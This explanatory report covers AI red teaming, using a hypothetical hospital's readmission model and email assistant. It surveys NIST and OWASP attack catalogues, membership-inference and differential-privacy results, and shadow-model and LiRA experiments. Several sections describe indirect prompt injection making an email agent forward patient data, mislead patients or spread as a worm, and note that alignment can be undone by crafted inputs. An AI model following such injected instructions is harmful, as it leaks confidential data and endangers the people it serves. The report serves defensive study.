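# Privacy and safety risks that red teams find in predictive and generative AI

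## What red teams test in predictive and generative AI

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, academics or volunteers, and programs do a growing part of the work. The failures they look for depend heavily on what the system produces, mainly on whether it makes predictions or generates content.

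Predictive AI, such as a fraud detector or face recogniser, outputs a label, score or forecast for an input. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, code or a sequence of actions. The two categories overlap, since a generative model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a customer's review is favourable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) organises its whole catalogue of attacks around these categories. It was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, which plans to update it every year (NIST, 2025). When it appeared in March 2025, predictive systems still dominated industrial use.

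A hypothetical hospital uses two AI systems, one predictive and one generative. The predictive model estimates readmission risk, and its developers trained it on the records of several thousand past patients. It takes a discharged patient's age, diagnoses, test results and earlier admissions and returns one number, the probability that the patient will be readmitted within thirty days. Nurses telephone the patients with the highest scores.

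The email assistant is a large language model connected to a clinician's inbox. The model was trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It reads incoming messages, fetches relevant passages from the hospital's documents (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation), and writes and sends replies. It is also an agent because it uses tools and takes actions over several steps.

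### Red teams, penetration tests and benchmarks

A red team is a group of people or programs that looks for failures in a system by probing it as an attacker or an unlucky user would. The name comes from military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it well before anyone applied it to AI. Companies still draw on computer security when they staff AI red teams. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, puts offensive security professionals and data scientists on one team as part of its information security work. The team's assessments begin like any security test, with reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, then cover weaknesses of the model and finally "harm and abuse", a category that NVIDIA acknowledges is unfamiliar to many security practitioners.

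OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an open community of security practitioners, distinguishes three kinds of test. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system through conventional weaknesses, such as a server without a password. For the readmission model, a penetration tester would check whether an outsider can get into the database of patient records. A performance test would check whether the model still scores a held-back set of records as accurately as before, since an unexplained drop can be a sign of tampering. An AI security test, which the guide classes as one part of AI red teaming, would check whether someone who can only submit records and read scores can still make the model give wrong scores or extract information from it.

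In practice, the two sorts of test soon overlap. The same guide contains a scheme for "penetration testing" of agents, with the language model's reasoning as the top layer, and it recommends combining both sorts of test. One remaining difference is that conventional flaws tend to be either present or absent, whereas a language model may answer the same input differently each time. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail.

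A benchmark puts the same predetermined prompts to every model and scores the answers, usually automatically. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example of a test from the industry group MLCommons with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A red team instead writes prompts for the particular system it is testing and changes them as results come in, concentrating on whatever seems weak. Ofcom divides the work into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, devise the attacks and enter them, analyse the outputs, then act on the findings and perhaps publish them. Because each team tailors its attacks, results from different teams are hard to compare. If one team breaks an assistant in a tenth of its attempts and another breaks a different assistant in a third, the two figures do not show which assistant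 is easier to break.

AI red teaming also has no agreed definition. Ofcom uses the term only for testing whether generative models produce harmful content, which would exclude the readmission model. Vassilev and colleagues define it more broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. Comparing predictive and generative AI requires the broader definition.

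### Security, privacy and safety

Security risk is the risk that someone subverts the system so that it serves them or stops serving its users. Privacy risk is the risk that information reaches someone who should not have it, which formal work on leakage defines precisely. Safety risk is the risk that the system's output or decision causes harm.

A single event can involve security, privacy and safety failures. Suppose a stranger sends the clinician an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them by forwarding a patient's test results and telling another patient to stop a medicine. The stranger has subverted the assistant, confidential information has leaked, and someone may fall ill. These risks can also occur separately. If the assistant replies to one patient with details of another because both appeared in the same thread, it has breached privacy without any attack.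 If the readmission model underestimates the risk for patients from a district that had few patients in its training records, those patients don't receive their telephone calls, even though nobody has attacked the system or leaked data.

The risks that a list of attacks covers depend on how its compilers define its scope. The definition of security in OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* includes preventing unauthorised disclosure, so a leak that an attacker causes is a security problem as well as a privacy one. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, the slides for a 2025 talk (Vassilev, 2025), divides risk into "inherent" (errors, invented facts, faulty implementation) and "adversarial" (deliberate action by an opponent). The NIST catalogue covers only adversarial risk, so by design it excludes the neglected district and the assistant that gets a dose wrong without an attacker's involvement.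 NVIDIA's harm-and-abuse phase does include such cases, since it covers unintentional bias and models that do not reflect the setting in which people use them. A red team that worked from the NIST catalogue alone would probably miss some of the most common ways a hospital system can harm patients.

### The attacker's access and timing

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or the model during training so that the trained system misbehaves. Other attacks happen while the finished model is in use, through its inputs and outputs. A backdoor is planted misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so someone usually has to plant it during training and then present the trigger during use.

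An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can read its parameters, the numbers set during training. NIST defines a white-box attack more strictly, as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data, so a person who has downloaded an openly published model without its data would count as "grey-box". Testers assume white-box access to learn what a worst-case attacker could do. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface. A black-box attacker learns more per query from a readmission model that returns "0.83" than from one that returns "high", and more from a language model that returns the probabilities of its words than from one that returns only text.

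Attacks found through white-box testing can also work on systems that the attacker cannot inspect. Vassilev and colleagues describe text strings developed on openly published language models that also defeat the safeguards of closed ones.

The two hospital systems differ most in who can control their inputs. The readmission model sits behind the hospital's login, so an outsider who wants to query it must first get an account or find a clinic that has one. Anyone who knows the clinician's email address can send input to the assistant without logging in. NIST uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's ability to change an email, document or web page that the model will read. The hospital's own testers, by contrast, can inspect every part of the readmission model because the hospital built it, but if an outside company hosts the assistant's language model, they can only query that model.

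### The NIST index of attacks

The NIST index has the advantage of covering predictive and generative AI under the same headings, though there are other schemes, such as the one Microsoft's red team uses to describe its cases. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by the attacker's goal and add a heading for the supply chain, meaning the outside models and components a developer relies on.

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
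|---|---|---|
| Availability (legitimate users cannot rely on getting a usable answer) | Data poisoning; clean-label poisoning; model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity (the system produces what the attacker wants) | Evasion; black-box evasion; targeted poisoning; backdoor poisoning; clean-label poisoning; clean-label backdoor; model poisoning | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; data poisoning; targeted poisoning; backdoor poisoning; misaligned outputs |
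| Privacy (restricted information gets out) | Membership inference; reconstruction; property inference; model extraction | Membership inference; data extraction; training data attacks; prompt extraction; leaking information from user interactions; compromising connected resources; prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning |
| Misuse (a user gets round the owner's restrictions) | No such heading | Prompt injection |
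| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

An attacker who wanted to make the readmission model useless could slip false records into its training data until its accuracy collapsed, or send it inputs designed to consume as much computing time and energy as possible (an energy-latency attack). Attacks on integrity are subtler. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a clinic that wanted its patients to look healthy might adjust minor codes in a record until the score fell. Targeted poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model misjudges a few chosen patients, while backdoor poisoning makes it misjudge any record that contains a trigger, such as an unusual pair of billing codes. In "clean-label" versions of poisoning, the attacker cannot falsify the outcomes attached to the planted records, only their other contents.

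Model poisoning means tampering with a model's parameters directly. It is most common in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Hospitals might choose this arrangement to avoid pooling their records, and one compromised hospital could then send updates that corrupt the model for all of them.

The privacy attacks on the readmission model target the people in its training data or the model itself. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. Reconstruction recovers training records or features typical of them. Model inversion, a type of reconstruction, produces a representative of a class, such as a typical face, but cannot directly return an actual record.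 Property inference learns a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with an addiction. Model extraction copies the model's parameters or behaviour by querying it.

Nearly every entry in the assistant's column involves prompt injection, the use of instructions that turn a generative system from its task. It works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any fetched documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that someone has typed into a form. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when a third party hides the instructions in something the system reads, in which case the user is often the victim.

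Researchers have demonstrated versions of the following attacks in prototypes and products. A hidden instruction in an email can make a language model carry out a long task before it answers, or stop using its search tool, so that the clinician waits or gets nothing useful. It can make the model summarise a message wrongly or suppress a source, which the index calls "misaligned outputs". It can make the model forward certain emails to an outside inbox ("compromising connected resources"), or coax the user into revealing information that the model then passes on ("leaking information from user interactions"). It can also make the model send a similar email to everyone in the contact list, so that the injection spreads as a worm.

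The remaining privacy attacks on the assistant do not require a hostile email. Prompt extraction recovers the hospital's standing instructions. Data extraction obtains passages that the model memorised in training, or private material in its current input, and Vassilev and colleagues note that asking for the data is sometimes enough. Despite the name, they use "training data attacks" for attacks made while the model is being trained.

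NIST's misuse category covers only the circumvention of technical restrictions, so it has no counterpart for predictive models, which have no refusals to circumvent. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around that refusal. For instance, a hospital employee might use one to make the assistant write something dangerous. An insurer that used readmission scores to turn away expensive patients would be misusing the model in the everyday sense, but not in NIST's.

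The privacy row has four entries for predictive AI and nine for generative AI, and the two share only membership inference. The higher count for generative AI partly reflects techniques that also appear in other rows, but the attacks differ in kind too. Attacks on predictive AI can reveal only the training data or the model's parameters. Attacks on a generative AI assistant can reveal these as well as the data it handles during use, including the user's inbox, fetched documents and the conversation, which safeguards on training data do not protect.

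An attack can be possible even if it is missing from a column. The generative index omits model extraction, yet Vassilev and colleagues describe work that used queries to recover part of the internal structure of commercial language models, and they include extraction in their diagram of generative attacks. The index also omits property inference, although researchers have carried it out on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Some details of the index may also change, because the web page for the report has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

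### Where OWASP's lists differ

The NIST index is a reference work, while OWASP AI Exchange provides a much shorter list that is closer to a starting point for testers. For predictive AI, it lists evasion, model exfiltration (theft of the parameters or the functionality) and model poisoning. For generative AI, it lists prompt injection, "sensitive data output from model" and insecure output handling, which occurs when other software uses generated text without enough checking, for example by running it as code. It lists six threats for agents, the third group: hijacking of the agent's goal, unauthorised use of tools, spread from one agent to others, poisoning of persistent memory, escape of the agent, and abuse of chains in which agents delegate to each other.

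OWASP and NIST differ partly in how they group attacks. OWASP includes corrupted data under "model poisoning", while NIST lists it separately. OWASP also treats the output of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection, while NIST lists data extraction as its own entry. Neither of the short lists for predictive and generative AI includes an attack aimed purely at availability, but the longer catalogue, OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats*, includes resource exhaustion.

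Sources disagree more substantially about whether copying a model violates privacy. Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under privacy and explain that researchers in the field use the word for the confidentiality of models as well as data. OWASP AI Exchange has one type of impact for the confidentiality of training and test data and another for the model as intellectual property. In its *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, the harm from a leaked model is that a competitor steals it or an attacker uses a copy to practice attacks without rate limits or detection. OWASP's *LLM10*, an older entry on language models, also focuses on commercial loss but adds that the thief may gain access to sensitive information inside the model.

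OWASP's separation seems clearer for a hospital. If a rival copies the readmission model, the hospital loses an asset, but no patient has been harmed yet. The copy still puts patients at risk because it gives the rival something close to white-box access, which can enable stronger attacks on the training records. Vassilev and colleagues similarly describe extraction as more often a step toward other attacks than an end in itself.

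OWASP's short predictive list omits every attack on the privacy of people in the training data, and the omission that matters most in practice is membership inference. A team that tested the readmission model against that list alone could report that it had covered all the key threats without checking whether the model reveals information about patients in its training data. OWASP does urge testers to consult the full set of threats, and its overview clearly describes membership inference. NVIDIA includes membership inference and inversion among the model vulnerabilities its red team looks for.

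The two bodies differ in emphasis on agents. Vassilev and colleagues treat agents as generative systems that are vulnerable to the same injections but whose mistakes have larger consequences, and wrote in 2025 that security research on them was still at an early stage. OWASP's contributors put agents in a separate group because tests of single questions and answers miss so much. Safeguards that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth, and an agent's memory can carry an attack from one session to the next.

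OWASP AI Exchange also cites a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent can leak sensitive data if it can receive text from an attacker, has access to the data, and can send information out. The email assistant meets all three conditions because strangers write to the clinician, the inbox is full of patients' details, and the assistant's job is to send replies. Requiring the clinician to approve each message would weaken the last condition, but OWASP AI Exchange advises red teams to also test whether false urgency or fatigue leads the clinician to approve a message they would have rejected on a careful reading.

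## What formal results say about leakage and control

A red team that fails to extract a patient's record from a model has shown only that its own attacks failed. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attack if the system meets the proof's assumptions. The clearest proofs about privacy concern membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a record was in the training data.

### Membership inference as a game

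Researchers define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out in five steps, which for the readmission model look like this:

1. The challenger draws a set of patient records from a larger population and trains the model on them.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set, and on tails they pick a fresh record from the same population.
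3. The challenger gives that record to the attacker, including the true outcome (whether the patient was readmitted).
4. The attacker queries the model, draws more records from the population if that helps, and answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such privacy games, treats any advantage over that baseline as a leak. The game assumes a well-informed attacker, who already has the full record and learns only whether the hospital trained on it.

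The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) describe an attack better than its share of wins. The TPR is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the FPR is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Most attacks compute a score and answer "member" above some threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Carlini and colleagues use an invented example to show why the share of wins misleads. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both win 50.05% of their games, but the first fully exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024)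 fixes the target record and then repeats the game, because an average over all patients can hide one whose record is easy to detect.

### Differential privacy and its bound

Training usually involves some randomness, so the same records can produce slightly different models. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of those models. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

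P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the training procedure, its output is the finished model, and e is about 2.718. When δ is zero, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The parameter δ is a small extra allowance, which Vassilev and colleagues interpret as the probability of an accidental leak. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The limit on the attacker follows almost immediately. Let D contain a certain patient's record and let D′ be the same database without it. Whatever the attacker's method, it divides all the models that training could produce into those that lead to the answer "member" and those that lead to "non-member". Let S be the models that lead to "member". Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the probability of answering "member" when the patient was in the data, which is the TPR, and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is the probability of the same answer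 when the patient was not, which is the FPR. Substituting them gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) states the same inequality in terms of detection and false alarms. The inequality holds even if the attacker can read every parameter and knows everything else about the patient.

If δ is 0 and the attacker accepts a 1% FPR, the TPR at ε = 1 can be at most about 2.7%, so the attacker misses more than 97 of every 100 members. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same formula gives a ceiling of 2,981%, which rules out nothing. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second bound, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, but at ε = 8 this only lowers the ceiling to 99.97%. The guarantee at ε = 8 is still useful against an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives, since an FPR of 0.001% caps the TPR at about 3%.

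Large values of ε are common in practice because smaller ones reduce accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. At that value, e^ε is over 300 million, so the formula gives almost no guarantee about membership. The census data don't necessarily leak, because the bound is only an upper limit on leakage, and the analysis behind a stated ε often assumes a worst case that the real procedure never reaches.

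*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) describes how testers can play the game many times and convert the attacker's success into a minimum value for ε. If an attack achieves a 10% TPR at a 1% FPR and δ is 0, then e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3 (allowing for sampling error). A developer's claim that ε = 1 would therefore be wrong. A failed attack yields only a low minimum, and a better attack might still succeed.

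Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. If the hospital retrains the model every month on the same patients, with ε = 1 each time, the combined guarantee against someone who sees all twelve versions is only ε = 12. Kairouz and colleagues note that, in general, the combined ε can't be lower than this sum without a larger δ, and they work out exactly how much a larger δ lowers it.

Differential privacy protects only individual records. Vassilev and colleagues note that it does not guarantee protection against model extraction, and that several papers report negative results when using it against property inference. For example, the share of patients with an addiction barely changes when one patient leaves the database, so a procedure can hide each patient's record and still reveal the share.

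### How often a positive answer is right

A patient cannot work out from these two rates alone how likely the attacker is to be right after answering "member", because that also depends on the base rate, the share of members among the people the attacker considers.

If half of 1,000 candidates are members, the attack with a 10% TPR and a 1% FPR correctly flags 50 members and wrongly flags 5 non-members, so about 91% of the people it flags are members. If an insurer instead runs it on records of four million people, of whom four thousand were in the hospital's training data, the attack flags 400 members and 39,960 non-members, so about 1% of the people it flags are members.

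The model and the attack are the same in both cases, but the game's coin flip sets the base rate at one half, so a result from the game can look far more alarming than the insurer's actual position. A base rate of one half can also be realistic, for instance if a former employee already knows that someone was a patient during roughly the right period. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) because the real base rate is often unknown.

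*Heavy-Tailed Privacy* (2025) describes how ε in differential privacy limits the change in an attacker's belief after seeing the output. When δ = 0, the odds that a person is a member of the dataset can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The following ceilings come from this rule and the two bounds above.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | Highest certainty if half are members | Highest certainty if one in a thousand is |
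|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.02% | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3% | 99.97% | 75% |

These numbers don't estimate how often leaks occur, which also depends on how many people try, what access they have and how close their attacks come to the ceiling. The formulas don't measure harm either. A correct guess counts the same for both datasets, although membership of the readmission data reveals only a hospital stay, far less than membership of the rare-disease study.

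### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that for some kinds of data, a model that learns general patterns but keeps no trace of any one patient must be less accurate than it could be.

Feldman scores how much a model memorises a record's label as the probability that the model predicts the label correctly after training with that record, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same data without it. A label counts as memorised if the score is large, say more than 0.5. In the membership inference game, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right has a TPR equal to the first probability and an FPR equal to the second. If a patient's outcome has a memorisation score of 0.5, the attacker's TPR for that patient is 50 percentage points above the FPR.

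The argument applies to data with a long tail, meaning a few common subgroups and many rare ones. In the hospital, these might be combinations of illnesses. Among n training records, some combinations will appear exactly once. A few of those belong to subgroups that make up about 1 in n of all patients, so future patients will have them too. Others are oddities that will hardly ever recur. One example of each is not enough for the learning algorithm to distinguish them. If it memorises neither, it gets the recurring subgroups wrong, and long-tailed data has enough of these for the errors to add up. To avoid those errors, it has to memorise the oddities as well.

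In its simplest form, the theorem puts the model's expected error at no less than

best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subgroup that appeared once in the data. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common subgroup is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, a model that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

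The proof needs several assumptions besides the long tail. The algorithm must have no prior information about which subgroups are common, and a lone example's label must not be predictable from the rest of the data. Learning that example must improve predictions for others in its subgroup. If some labels are wrong, the recorded label must still be the most likely one. These conditions are plausible for many image and text collections. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from standard image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. The conditions may fit the readmission model less well, because if age and the number of earlier admissions predict most outcomes, even for unusual patients, there is little need to memorise individual patients.

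*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether theoretical settings like Feldman's generalise to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, stresses that some memorised examples do not help the model predict anything. A developer therefore cannot cite Feldman's theorem to excuse every memorised record, though the theorem explains why it is hard to remove only the useless ones.

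Strong differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. If ten labels are equally likely for a lone example, Feldman's formula implies that a model with ε = 1 and δ = 0 gives the recorded label at most 27% of the time on average. Such limits reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In another of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subgroups, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Capping memorisation at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. A limit on memorisation could therefore reduce accuracy most for patients from the district with few training records, who could also be among the most exposed without one.

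Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, and the readmission model has only one yes-or-no label per patient. A language model can memorise whole passages. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Brown and others, who constructed a task where high accuracy also requires memorisation. The task is to predict the next symbol, much as language models do. Researchers have to measure how much real language models memorise.

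### Limits on suppressing a model's outputs

A hospital also wants to control what its email assistant writes. Developers use further training, often called alignment, to make harmful output rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it, some input will bring the behaviour back. A rarer behaviour may need a longer input, but the length in the proof grows only with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is.

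The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, where training has made the ill-behaved component's weight very small. The input text changes these weights, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common precautions: a fixed system prompt, a conversation in which the model's own refusals count against the attacker, and a procedure that generates several answers and picks the best one. Each precaution increases the length of input that the proof requires, but none makes the bad behaviour unreachable.

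Language models normally give every possible word at least a tiny probability, so training alone can hardly remove a behaviour completely. But the theorem also requires the model's ill-behaved component to behave badly whatever the input, and to stay measurably different from the well-behaved component as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract such components from a real model to check this, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. Their results on Llama 2, an openly published model, broadly matched the theory, and a few sentences of input were enough to draw out the bad behaviour. These results make the assumptions credible for a bare model.

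They fit a complete system less well. A hospital could screen incoming emails, check replies before they leave and limit the length of what the assistant reads. The closest thing to a filter in the proof is a procedure that picks the best of several answers, but it always returns something, whereas a filter can block every answer. To get past a filter, an attacker needs an input that changes the model's behaviour and also leads to output that the filter accepts. The theorem neither proves nor rules out that such an input exists, and filters do make mistakes. Wolf and colleagues accept that limits on input length could work as a safeguard in theory. Restricting the assistant's tools is more dependable, because no email can make the assistant change a prescription if it doesn't have permission to.

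*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how far training can raise a model's average reward, a score for desirable answers, for a given distance from the original model. In tests on safety and summarisation data, picking the best of several answers came close to that limit. But Wolf and colleagues proved that this precaution is insufficient under their assumptions, so a method can be nearly optimal on average and still fail against a determined attacker.

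A hospital deciding whether to deploy the assistant would also want to know how often clinicians will encounter harmful output. The theorem shows that a triggering input exists, but not how often one will turn up in an inbox. Its behaviour score rates each sentence from −1 to +1 without accounting for consequences, so a rude reply to a colleague could score as badly as a wrong dose sent to a patient.

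## Experiments on what predictive models reveal about their training data

To measure how well real attacks work, researchers usually train a model on part of a dataset, run the attack on records from that part and from the rest, and count how often it correctly identifies whether a record was used in training.

### The loss threshold

The simplest form of membership inference uses the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a model that outputs probabilities, the loss on a record is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the hospital readmitted a patient and the readmission model had given readmission a probability of 0.83, the loss is 0.19. If the probability had been 0.30, the loss would be 1.20. Records from the training data tend to have lower losses than new ones.

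In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) built an attack on this tendency that needs only one query. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and compares it with the average loss on the training data, which developers often publish. If the record's loss is low, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data, making it a "member". The attack was tested on models for three standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). Half of the images tested were members. The attack's precision, the share of its "member" guesses that were correct, was 50.5% on MNIST, 69% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

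The attack also found more than 99% of the members, but it did so by labeling a large share of all records as members. On CIFAR-10, those two figures imply a false positive rate (FPR) of about 44%.

Yeom and colleagues also proved a link between this kind of leak and overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training data than on new data. If an attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model predicts it correctly, the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds the false positive rate (FPR) by exactly the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

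Overfitting is therefore enough to cause a leak, but it isn't necessary. To show this, Yeom and colleagues wrote a malicious training program that uses secret keys to add a few disguised records for each real one. Anyone with the keys can query the model with the disguised versions and see whether it learned them. In large enough networks, this identified nearly all the records in the training data, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. A hospital that trains its readmission model with a supplier's closed software could not rule out such a program by checking the model's accuracy on new patients.

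### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had already developed a more elaborate attack, which learns from practice models what membership looks like:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on different parts of this collection, with the same algorithm or cloud service that produced the target.
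3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains another model to predict these labels from the outputs, with a separate version for each class.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and passes the output to that last model.

One test used records of hospital stays that Texas had released for 2006 to 2009. Google's cloud service trained a model on 10,000 of the records to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone. The model predicted the procedure correctly for 67% of its training records and 52% of new ones. The attack used ten shadow models and was tested on equal numbers of training records and other records. Its precision was 66% overall, above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. Across the datasets tested,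 precision was generally higher for classes with fewer training records, which suggests that patients with uncommon procedures were more exposed.

The attack worked much better against models with more possible answers. Shokri and colleagues sorted shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 types and trained a model for each grouping. Precision rose from 50.5% with two types to 93.5% with a hundred. The attack was also no better than guessing against a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. With two possible answers, the second probability is always one minus the first, so the attacker sees only one number. The readmission model also has two possible answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

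Hiding detail in the model's output weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attack was right 83% of the time against a neural network that Shokri and colleagues trained themselves on the Texas records. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place reduced this to 81%. When the model returned only the name of the most likely procedure, the attack was still right 73% of the time, because the model's mistakes on patients in its training data differ from its mistakes on other patients.

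### LiRA and the false positive rate

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, although some are easy to predict even for a model that has never trained on them. As *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes, setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the attack. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does this by asking how the target model would probably treat one particular record with and without training on it:

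1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each one gives to the correct answer, and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its answer in the same way and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
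5. The attacker answers "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, chosen to keep the FPR low.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for the CIFAR images. Each took about six minutes to train, so training all of them one after another would take about a day. The attacker can reuse them for every record in the collection. The researchers then compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same models. The "outliers only" attack in the table, by Long and others, makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

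| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest average accuracy of the four, yet it confidently identifies far more members than the loss threshold or the original shadow-model attack. The loss threshold gets most of its accuracy from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues found that all of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest losses were non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest losses were members. Such an attack would not help an insurer identify former patients. This is why researchers now report the TPR at a very low FPR. At its CIFAR-10 rates,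 LiRA would correctly identify about 2,100 of 25,000 members and wrongly flag 25 of 25,000 non-members.

Experiments with LiRA also suggest that overfitting is an unreliable warning sign. More overfitted models were generally more vulnerable, but Carlini and colleagues found that one model could be 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap between training and test accuracy. More accurate models also tended to leak more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) proposes a different indicator, the ratio of test loss to training loss, which closely tracks LiRA's success. A hospital could monitor this ratio without running an attack, but could not use it to identify which patients are exposed, because it is a single figure for the whole model.

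### Which records are most exposed

To find out what makes a record easy to detect, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the "in" and "out" curves were for each image. The curves nearly coincided for ordinary images. They were further apart for photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection, and much further apart for deliberately mislabeled images. The hospital's closest equivalents to the unusual images would be patients who differ from most others and patients whose records contain a serious error, although the experiment used only photographs.

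According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small groups of patients often memorise a lot, which is an additional problem for small hospitals. The paper describes models trained on the data sets common in clinical AI as more vulnerable than models trained on millions of examples. It measures leakage with the older kind of shadow-model attack, and by its own account the true risk may be higher than its results indicate.

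### LiRA on the readmission model

Suppose an analyst at an insurer has a login to the readmission model through a clinic and has records of similar patients. The analyst wants to know whether the hospital trained the model on the record of a woman with a rare combination of illnesses who was readmitted within thirty days. The numbers in this example are invented.

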